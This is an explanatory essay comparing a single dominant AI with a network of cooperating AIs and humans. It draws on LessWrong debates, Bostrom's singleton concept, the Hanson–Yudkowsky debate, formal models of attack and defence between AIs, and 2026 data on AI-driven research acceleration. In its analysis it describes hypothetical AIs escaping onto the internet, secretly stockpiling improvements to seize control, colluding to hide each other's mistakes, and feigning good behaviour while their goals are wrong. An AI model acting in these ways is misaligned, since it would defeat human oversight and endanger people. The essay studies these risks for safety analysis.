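# Whether a network of cooperating AIs and humans is safer than a single dominant AI

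## The argument and what each scenario assumes

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how many powerful AI systems there will be. Some expect a single system to improve itself quickly, overtake every rival and end up in control of the world, so that its makers get one chance to give it the right goals. Others expect many systems of similar strength to develop alongside the people who build and use them, with good behaviour spreading because developers and customers keep the systems that behave well and drop those that do not. People who expect one dominant system will work on specifying its goals or influencing which project builds it, while those who expect a network have more reason to work on competition, monitoring and the legal and economic position of humans.

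A short exchange on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, contains both positions. It took place around 2014 in the comments under *Will AGI surprise the world?*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that performs at or above the human level across many domains. The post was about whether governments and funders would see AGI coming. Muehlhauser expected them to respond, much as they had to global warming, but to coordinate too poorly to ensure a good outcome.

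The argument about networks grew out of a question on decision theory. One commenter suggested that very intelligent agents would all see the merit of cooperating. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips, the stock example of a machine with goals indifferent to humans, might then reserve something for humanity, provided humans would have done the same for it if they had ended up in control. Another commenter answered that the terms of any bargain depend on bargaining position, so the paperclip-maker has no reason to concede much if a human-friendly outcome was never likely. The reply was that the universe is so big that a hundred-billionth of it would give humanity a whole galaxy.

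*Will AGI surprise the world?* records a commenter's suggestion that safety might be relatively easy to achieve by "creating networks of interacting agents (including interacting with us)". The commenter saw no need to assume that a single AI would become very powerful very quickly, since intelligence and friendliness could develop in parallel and in small steps. Asked how this would work, the commenter gave the example of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Engineers make many attempts to improve ability and friendliness together, and the surrounding ecosystem of AIs and users will "select for friendliness that works". The commenter agreed that this requires the whole network to develop at roughly the same rate. The other person in the discussion still thought that a single dominant AI was a likely scenario, and that this had little to do with cooperation.

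Elsewhere in the thread, one participant argued that control must improve along with power, because an AI that grew less reliable as it grew more powerful would stop being a commercially viable product. Another replied that a doomsday device need not be commercially viable, since it only has to be used once.

A later LessWrong post, *ai co operation and ai alignment*, asks whether it might be easier to build a cooperative ecosystem, in which humans and AIs each have a rational interest in respecting the other's goals, than to force AIs to share human values.

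### Singletons, friendliness and takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for the single-winner outcome. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent computer, or even a moral code, if enough agents adopted it and enforced it on everyone else. It can also be internally diverse, as a liberal democracy is.

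Bostrom's definition is so broad that a group of AIs that agreed on one set of rules and could impose it on every newcomer would be close to a singleton. The network scenario therefore covers only futures in which many AIs and humans of comparable power interact and none can override the rest.

"Friendliness" is the older term for what most researchers now call alignment. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an essay on MIRI under its earlier name, describes Friendly goals as "reasonably harmonious with what humans want". That is a stronger property than cooperativeness, because AIs in a network could keep every promise they made to each other and still be unfriendly. As one commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out, game theory predicts nothing until you specify what the players care about. If they care only about themselves, the result is cooperation between selfish parties.

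"Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) distinguishes a soft takeoff, in which many sectors of society change together in response to incremental advances, from a harder one in which a single project "goes foom", or shoots ahead of all the others. These discussions usually associate speed with concentration, though either can occur without the other. A fast takeoff spread over several laboratories might leave no single project dominant, while a slow one could still produce a dominant project if the leader's advantage compounds. The economist Robin Hanson and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the point at length in 2008.

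### A forecast, a comparison and a recommendation

Advocates of networks often conflate three claims: that a network will come about, that it is safer than a single dominant AI, and that we should aim for a network. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

The LessWrong commenter slid from the forecast to something like the recommendation. The more alternative scenarios there are, the comment ran, the less likely the MIRI scenario becomes and the less need there is for MIRI's solution. The point about likelihood is sound, since probability given to other futures has to come from somewhere. The point about need does not follow, because it takes for granted that the other futures are safe without similar work. If we leave aside any third kind of future, the overall risk is:

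P(catastrophe) = P(singleton) × P(catastrophe given a singleton) + P(network) × P(catastrophe given a network)

A hypothetical example shows how much the last term matters. Suppose a singleton carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, and someone who was 80% confident of a singleton reads about the alternatives and drops to 40%. If a network carries a 10% risk, this change lowers their estimate of the overall risk from 42% to 26%. If a network carries a 70% risk, the same change raises their estimate from 54% to 62%. Even if a network is the safer outcome, a 40% chance of a singleton remains, which is ample reason for somebody to keep working on the singleton's goals.

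So the comparison needs its own argument, and the best one available comes from Bostrom, who otherwise leans towards singletons. A world with several centres of power can make a serious mistake somewhere and still recover. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states can overtake it, intervene in it or take in the people who leave. Better ideas also arrive from abroad, and more successful societies serve as models for reform. None of this happens in a bad singleton, where "all the eggs are in one basket".

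The opposing worry is that competition among AIs selects for the wrong traits. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field's proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) report arguments that a hard takeoff leaves the least time to prepare and correct errors, but that a soft takeoff might be just as bad. A soft takeoff allows multiple AGIs to compete, and those least burdened with goals such as respecting human values could prevail. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard raises a similar concern in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He describes his political instincts as somewhat libertarian but his proposed AI design as "collectivist and intrusive". He accepts the mismatch because a libertarian approach would set AI systems competing in ways that may endanger humans, and because safety constraints on competing systems may be difficult to enforce.

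Even if a network forms, it may not last. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Millidge (2025) called a future with one dominant AI "AI monotheism" and a future with many "AI polytheism", and gave a largely hopeful account of polytheism. He still conceded that AIs able to copy themselves, exchange mental states directly and merge might find it worthwhile to join one large "super-mind". Since nothing escapes from a singleton once it exists, he expects that outcome to become more likely over time. Bostrom also thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond. The fact that several AI developers are closely matched today is little evidence for or against either prediction.

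The recommendation depends on the risks of pursuing each scenario as well as on its outcome. Bostrom observed that trying to create a singleton by force is risky when the opponents have significant power, and that trying to prevent one can be risky too. A person could consistently believe that a well-made singleton would be the safest possible outcome and still oppose every actual attempt to build one.

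### Why cooperation is not automatic

The case for a network assumes that AIs will find it worthwhile to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why they might not. Two players, A and B, each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2 / 2 | 0 / 3 |
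| A defects | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets one more point by defecting in either case, and the same holds for B. Two players who care only about their own scores therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 2 each they would get if both cooperated. The game describes two AI developers in a race if "cooperate" means "finish the safety tests" and "defect" means "skip them and release first".

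Intelligence does not make selfish players cooperate in a single round, because defecting is the correct choice however clever the opponent is. Players can have reason to cooperate if they expect to meet again and remember how the other behaved, if a third party punishes defectors, or if they already care about each other's payoffs.

The table also leaves out everyone except the two players. When two companies fix prices instead of undercutting each other, they solve their prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense. Two AIs that cover up each other's mistakes similarly cooperate in a way that harms the humans who rely on them. A safe network needs AIs that cooperate in some matters and refuse to in others, and a general tendency to cooperate won't help them distinguish the two.

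### A society of AIs that polices itself

An early LessWrong post, based on a discussion at a Cambridge meetup, explored what could hold such a network together. It proposed a friendly AI society in which friendliness is a property of the group and individual machines do not have to be flawless. The attraction is that nobody has to program perfect restrictions into a self-modifying machine more intelligent than its programmers.

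The post imagines a paperclip-maximising AI that escapes onto the internet and finds other AIs already there, including one devoted to toothbrushes and another to candlesticks, all growing at a moderate pace and polite to one another. They give the newcomer some computing power as a welcome gift and point it to the rules, under which it is impolite to steal computing resources, take over other AIs, create thousands of identical clones, or lie. The universe has room for plenty of paperclips and plenty of toothbrushes, but an AI can pursue its goal only if its peers do not destroy it within the year for being impolite.

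This society can be stable in the short term only if two conditions hold. First, a group of AIs must be able to bring down a single member that is slightly smarter than any of them, for instance by sending humans a jointly signed request to issue an antivirus update and reboot certain computers. Second, the AIs must be able to see what each member is doing and how fast it is growing, so secrecy counts as an offence. To discourage surprise attacks, the AIs would keep software improvements in a common store and release them early if a member attempted a takeover. With 999 law-abiding AIs contributing two or three improvements each, a rebel would have to stockpile thousands in secret and keep them all up to date. Humans would start the society with founding members built to limit their own growth and teach newcomers how to behave.

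Caution might even be an advantage. The post compares a fast-growing AI to an investment fund that gains 20% in nine years out of ten, when its rivals gain 10%, but loses everything in the tenth. An AI that grows faster than its peers does no better than the fund if they can unite against it in time.

The main critic in the comments raised three worries. The first was that the society might have the wrong values. If politeness comes first and everything else has to emerge by luck, everyone might be too polite to block some routes to extinction. The second was that norms that are too rigid risk stagnation or totalitarianism, while looser norms could let values change without limit. The third was unequal power. Human societies are already very unequal although all humans run on much the same hardware, and nobody knows how far inequality would compound among minds that differ far more. The critic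 also noted that the stable society might contain no humans at all, and that humans hold all the bargaining power only until such AIs exist.

The post answers the worry about drift by saying that the AIs would plan the drift together, with their own survival and objectives in mind. It calls whether any fondness for humanity would survive "a secondary question". For humans, it is the most important question, and the proposal has no mechanism for preserving that fondness. The post also admits that "all bets are off" once an AI can build computing resources out of sight of the others, whether in space or through self-replicating nanotechnology.

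### What the network needs

The friendly AI society makes explicit most of the assumptions behind the Siri comparison. A safe network has to meet five conditions for as long as it lasts.

- Progress has to stay roughly even. Millidge draws a useful line here between an AI that is more powerful than anybody and one that is more powerful than everybody. A network can survive a front-runner as long as the rest, acting together, remain stronger. Whether that is realistic is the central issue in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.
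- Selection has to reward cooperation that is good for people. Developers and users can select only for what they observe, and Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AGI with the wrong goals might behave correctly for the whole time that society was trying to socialise it. Experiments on cooperation among language-model agents test how current systems treat each other. The episode in 2025 when OpenAI released an excessively flattering version of its GPT-4o model is evidence about what users reward.
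- The cooperation has to include humans. One reader of Millidge's talk could imagine machines developing trust, reputation and coalitions, but saw no good reason to be confident that humans would be part of them. The gradual disempowerment argument, according to which humans could lose influence without any AI ever seizing power, presses on this condition.
- AIs have to check one another. Large numbers do not guarantee it. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that when minds can copy themselves and communicate perfectly, the copies may be better understood as parts of a whole than as separate individuals, and a thousand copies of one model may share one blind spot. The engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for having AI systems check each other's work depends on avoiding collusion of this kind.
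- People have to be able to repair failures. The recovery mechanisms that Bostrom describes all presuppose that somebody outside the failure survives it and has time to act. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering model is a small example of a repair, and Google DeepMind's proposal for regulated markets of AI agents would put some of the brakes in place beforehand.

The assumption of even progress is mostly needed for the network to exist. The other four assumptions determine whether the network is safer than a single dominant AI, and the LessWrong commenter defended only the one about selection.

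### What the singleton needs

The singleton scenario requires fewer conditions. One project has to gain a decisive lead, meaning an advantage large enough to impose its will on all others. Bostrom adds that the project could then use its superiority to stop the others from catching up. The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky bears on this condition as directly as on even progress, since the two conditions are near opposites.

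The system's goals also have to be right beforehand. Even a reasonable-sounding goal can fail. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's example, a machine told to maximise the satisfaction of human preferences might alter people's brains so that they wanted whatever was easiest to provide. Other actors in a network might notice and resist, but a singleton can by definition defeat resistance, and Bostrom thought one with good enough surveillance might be stable for ever. Yudkowsky responded by trying to get the goals right in advance. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of a meeting with outside critics, he says that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own and that MIRI's mission was to "just go do it".

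Finally, whoever controls the system has to be trustworthy. An AI that reliably does what its owner wants gives that owner the decisive lead, and one danger Bostrom lists is that a small group uses such a lead to harm everyone else or to take enormous amounts of resources. This condition is easy to overlook because discussions of a runaway AI tend to assume that nobody controls it. Anyone proposing a single AI project, national or international, has to specify who would run it and who could stop them. Such proposals are also relevant to whether one project without rivals would have more time to get the goals right.

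The consequences depend on which of the singleton's conditions fails. If no project gains a decisive lead, power stays divided and safety depends on the network's five conditions. If a project gains the lead with the wrong goals or the wrong people in charge, nobody is left with the power to correct it.

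## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and whether one developer can pull far ahead

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether progress in AI would stay even across projects or let one take a decisive lead. MIRI later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought that a single AI able to improve its own design could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought that progress comes from many small innovations that people share, trade and copy, so growth stays spread out.

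### Tools that improve tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that can improve one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next. It waits to enter other industries until its costs are low enough to dominate most of them. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

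The nearest real case Hanson knew of a team with a head start on self-improving tools was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a skilled team that spent years doing so. Their 1968 demonstration in San Francisco introduced the public to the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If such a head start were enough to overtake the world, Engelbart's team should have had a decent chance. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

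Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He stressed what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better text editor helps an engineer somewhat, but the engineer still thinks with the same brain. An AI that rewrites its own design can become a better designer, and each gain can make the next one easier to find. Yudkowsky thought this explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's team did not. He added that many firms can use the same good design at once unless patents prevent it, whereas an AI that seized the poorly defended computers on the internet could then keep later AIs from taking them.

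Hanson did not see why AIs would build on past wins any more than human teams with tools do. He asked instead what makes the best competitor in any field much better than the others. He thought gaps widen when competitors start with very different resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They narrow when firms buy inputs from one another, own shares in one another, follow common standards or learn what their rivals are doing.

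Hanson's best argument is historical. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much smaller gaps between competitors, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. It would be strong evidence against him if a developer kept its improvements secret and drew steadily further ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky's best argument is that no past inventor could redesign their own mind, so Engelbart's failure to pull far ahead is weak evidence about a machine that can. His view would be much less plausible if AI came to do most of the research at one company and that company's rivals stayed as close as before.

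Knowing whether one developer can pull far ahead would not settle whether a single dominant AI or a cooperating network is safer. Hanson once wrote as if a dominant competitor were "unfriendly" by definition. Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than any other could be perfectly friendly if it had the right values, and Hanson reworded the sentence.

### How a constant time lag can become a decisive lead

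If progress speeds up, a rival can stay the same amount of time behind the leader while falling further behind in ability. Suppose the rival always reaches the leader's present level 12 weeks later. If capability doubles every *d* weeks, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(12/*d*).

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in 12 weeks | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 24 weeks | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
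| 12 weeks | 1 | 2 times |
| 6 weeks | 2 | 4 times |
| 2 weeks | 6 | 64 times |

The rival is exactly 12 weeks behind in every row and has made no mistakes. At the slow pace it is a serious competitor, but at the fast pace its best system may be unable to resist the leader's. A 12-week lead can therefore become decisive just because everyone is moving faster.

The calculation simplifies capability to a single number. Nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive, and a 64-fold advantage on some test doesn't necessarily mean 64 times the power in the world. Scarce computing power or slow factories might also delay the leader long enough for the rival to catch up.

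Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to real models. It compares closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its measure of ability, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. On this measure, open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months. The task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models could. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would let closed models complete tasks 21 times as long.

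Mozilla's figures suggest that the followers are currently gaining on the leaders. The length of tasks that open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months. If the trends for open and leading models both continued, the open models would catch up in about 11 months.

### When one power results and when several do

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future the "polarity problem". Time lags are central to their models of it. In the simplest model, two AIs both seek power. The AI that starts first launches an attack as soon as it can, and the other prepares a defence as soon as it can. The attack permanently disempowers the second AI unless its defence is already complete.

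Four durations matter at the outset. Takeoff time (TT) is how long an AI needs to become able to plan an attack or a defence, and the model assumes that it is the same for both AIs. Lag time (LT) is how much later the second AI begins. Attack time (AT) and defence time (DT) are how long each then needs to act. The first AI can strike after TT + AT, and the second is safe after LT + TT + DT. One power results if

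TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, which simplifies to AT < LT + DT.

Takeoff time cancels out of the condition, so a slow takeoff does not by itself protect the second AI. The condition also favours attackers, because a defender that works as fast as the attacker still loses if it has to make up the lag.

Suppose a rival is 12 weeks behind the leading developer, and an attack takes 20 weeks to prepare and a defence takes 4. The rival's defence is ready after 16 weeks, before the attack, so two powers remain. If more capable AIs prepare both four times as fast, the attack takes 5 weeks and the defence takes 1. But the lag is still 12 weeks, so the defence is ready after 13 weeks, 8 weeks too late. Speed therefore matters, because it shortens attacks and defences without necessarily shortening the lag.

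Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to turn rough beliefs into a probability. In one example, someone expects the lag to last months, attacks and defences to take days, and defences to take about half as long as attacks. That person might put 92% on cases in which the lag or the defence time alone exceeds the attack time, which makes a single power certain. In the other 8% of cases, an attack takes longer than either, but some of these also end in a single power because the lag and the defence time together exceed the attack time. The probability of a single power is therefore at least 92%.

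The result depends heavily on the assumption that the AIs will fight. The model rules out bargaining, gives the attacker only one round, and makes every attack on an unprepared rival succeed. Two AIs that would rather trade than risk a war could coexist even if one was able to win. The simplest model also omits coalitions and the possibility that many weaker agents together would be stronger than the leader. It is still a useful guide to what would help a network survive, such as shorter lags, defences prepared in advance, and obstacles that slow attacks.

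The two philosophers think several powers would probably be safer for humans. If each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner gives humanity a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would be friendly. This reasoning assumes the chances are independent. If every developer uses similar training methods, the AIs might nearly all turn out friendly or nearly all turn out unfriendly, and a large population would be little safer than a single winner. The philosophers themselves warn that humans could become civilian casualties in a long war between AIs.

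### Evidence for even progress

Most public measurements compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which is a fair test of Hanson's claim that innovations spread. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that puts models from different years on one scale, and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

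These lags have no obvious trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its 2024 release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Part of the variation depends on when the lag is measured, since it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4.

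Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Both estimates may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4–6 months behind on tests with public data but 8–10 months behind on tests whose data developers could not see. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated one index to predict that open models would catch up on the date in its title, but Raschka measured a lag of three months that day.

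Open-weight models are not the leader's closest competitors, however. A network could also consist of a few closed developers, and two of them recently solved the same hard problem in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Two companies whose systems can both solve a problem of that difficulty are probably not far apart in capability. The shared date is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't show when each system first found a proof. A company with an unpublished proof has a strong reason to release it once a rival has published.

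### Evidence for a widening lead

Release dates can also mislead because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in ability and an otherwise steady rate of progress. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, progress is clearly faster than before.

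Those data come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal records and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

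Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. That secrecy also removes one of the factors that Hanson expected to keep competitors close.

The main published measurement is an internal capability index, on which Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The difference could mean that Anthropic is leaving the others behind, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises two other explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

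*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently methods use it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic employees informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

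Hanson and Yudkowsky could each find support in these numbers. That a tenfold increase in effective labour only doubles progress suggests that much still depends on other inputs, as Hanson would expect. But a company's AI is now helping to build its own successor, the loop that Yudkowsky thought Engelbart lacked. Cotra expects the effect to compound as the AIs improve.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, changed its predictions in response. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. They all now expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers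 deliberately slow down. They relied on the METR assessment more than any other single source, so their forecast does not independently confirm it. They also think that China could probably steal the recipe for such a system, and perhaps the system itself. Such theft would keep the leader's advantage small, though few advocates of a network would welcome it.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has AI that helps to build its successor. In September 2026, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labour. By the time of its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), the agents were completing 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their abilities were uneven. They succeeded at 79% of the work of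 monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks of writing code to serve models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). People still set the research priorities, and in the September data more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

If several companies accelerate together, the time between them may hardly change, but that does not make the network safe, as the earlier table shows. At twice the former pace, Raschka's 93-day lag contains as much progress as 186 days used to. At METR's lower figure of 1.4 times the former pace, it contains as much as 130 days used to. The evidence for even progress is therefore compatible with the evidence for a widening lead, because one is measured in days and the other in capability. On this evidence, no developer has a decisive lead, but the same lag in days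 is becoming more dangerous.

### Proposals to slow the leaders down

Senior figures at the leading companies have begun to ask for limits on this acceleration. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on risks can keep up. The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

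The most specific plan came at the end of November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with employee-like access to the companies. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version of this wait and is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

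A wait of this kind could help a network by lengthening the doubling time, so that a given lag gives the leader a smaller advantage. In the example of the rival 12 weeks behind, lengthening the doubling time from two weeks to six would reduce the leader's advantage from 64 times to 4 times. The wait may also shorten the lag. Anthropic's pledge covers only models that advance the frontier of capabilities, and a rule worded that way would restrain whoever was in front while the others caught up.

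*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds a waiting period to the AI Futures Project's latest model of takeoff. In that model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September for an extra year or two.

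A waiting period will slow developers less than its length implies if they are free to redirect the computing power it releases. OpenAI's own records suggest that this happens. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI concluded that discussions about pacing should also cover what happens to the computing power that new controls free up.

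Critics who want a much longer slowdown are unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and judged the 14-day pledge closer to slowing to 85. If there were six more generations of models, as Häggström assumed for the sake of argument, the waiting time would total 84 days.

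Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, raises the problem of countries that do not take part in a slowdown. Lifland believes that making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate, resuming only if China seems determined to race regardless.

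Even the modest proposal has this problem. In Gould and Bostock's model, a 60-day wait causes a delay of 126 days, which is longer than the 93 days by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed in December. The comparison is rough, since one figure comes from a simulation and the other from public releases. But a country that adopted the wait alone might lose the lead to a developer it can't regulate, which would leave the network no more even than before.

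So the network scenario may depend on rules of this kind. The LessWrong commenter who favoured networks assumed that AIs would develop at roughly the same rate, and the lags measured so far are consistent with that. Once AI does much of the research, however, a lag of the same length no longer guarantees comparable power, and competition alone gives the leader no reason to wait. A pacing rule could restrain the leader if it covered every developer near the front and limited what they did with the computing power it freed. Enforcing it worldwide would require an authority that no developer or state could defy, which might itself be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

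## Proposals for a single AI project

If enforcing limits on AI worldwide takes an authority that nobody can defy, one option is to create it deliberately. Some proposals would merge the leading developers into one project, or shut down all but one of them, before any company pulls ahead. Supporters expect a single project to end the race, spend more time on safety and stop anybody else from building dangerous AI. Opponents would rather manage a race than give so much power to one organisation.

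### The case for one project

Bostrom thought the main advantage of a good singleton was that it could solve problems that independent powers cannot solve separately, such as arms races, which waste resources even if war never comes and which neither side can safely stop first. A singleton could also change the rules of competition so that they no longer rewarded traits that nobody values. He also thought that a singleton created before a powerful technology was developed might share the gains from it more fairly than whoever won the race for it.

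Merging the AI developers would end the prisoner's dilemma in which each has a reason to skip safety tests to stay ahead of the others. A single project with no rivals could also pause for a year if a test went badly, whereas a company with a competitor three months behind would probably lose its lead by doing so.

Time matters most to people who think, as Yudkowsky did, that the first very powerful system must have the right goals from the start. His best-known proposal for those goals, "coherent extrapolated volition", was that the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. This would spare the programmers from writing out a complete list of human values, which nobody knows how to do, but they would still have to specify the extrapolation correctly, and on the first attempt if takeoff was fast.

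Even without a race, more developers would make more attempts to build AGI, and each attempt carries some risk. A commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a LessWrong post, compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both safe and unsafe systems. A single project could inspect each ball closely. If it drew a safe one, it could use that system for safety research to improve the odds of the next draw, and it could wait to draw again until it was confident. Independent developers have no joint procedure for deciding when to stop.

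Other commenters thought that centralisation would slow progress, and argued about the precedents. The Manhattan Project was fast, but almost nobody in the West had been working on an atomic bomb before it started, so it is a poor guide to merging companies that are already well advanced. Nuclear fusion research slowed after a faction that wanted to build a single very large reactor won most of the government funding. Critics of this example replied that fusion was held back because the materials and computers it needed did not yet exist. Whether a delay improves safety depends on its cause, since deliberate testing helps but paperwork holds up safety researchers along with everyone else.

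### OpenAI's bet on many AIs

OpenAI's founders took the opposite view when they launched the company as a nonprofit in December 2015. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted their statement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Co-chair Elon Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that having many AIs was probably good. When Levy asked whether open technology would also empower a Dr. Evil, the other co-chair, Sam Altman, answered that most humans are good and together contain the few who are not. He argued that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor in the same way, but that nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

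Scott Alexander replied a few days later on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought it was a mistake to focus on Dr. Evil, because that worry assumes somebody can control a superintelligent AI. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests a system until confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral already has the easier job, and if Dr. Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless developer sets the pace for everyone.

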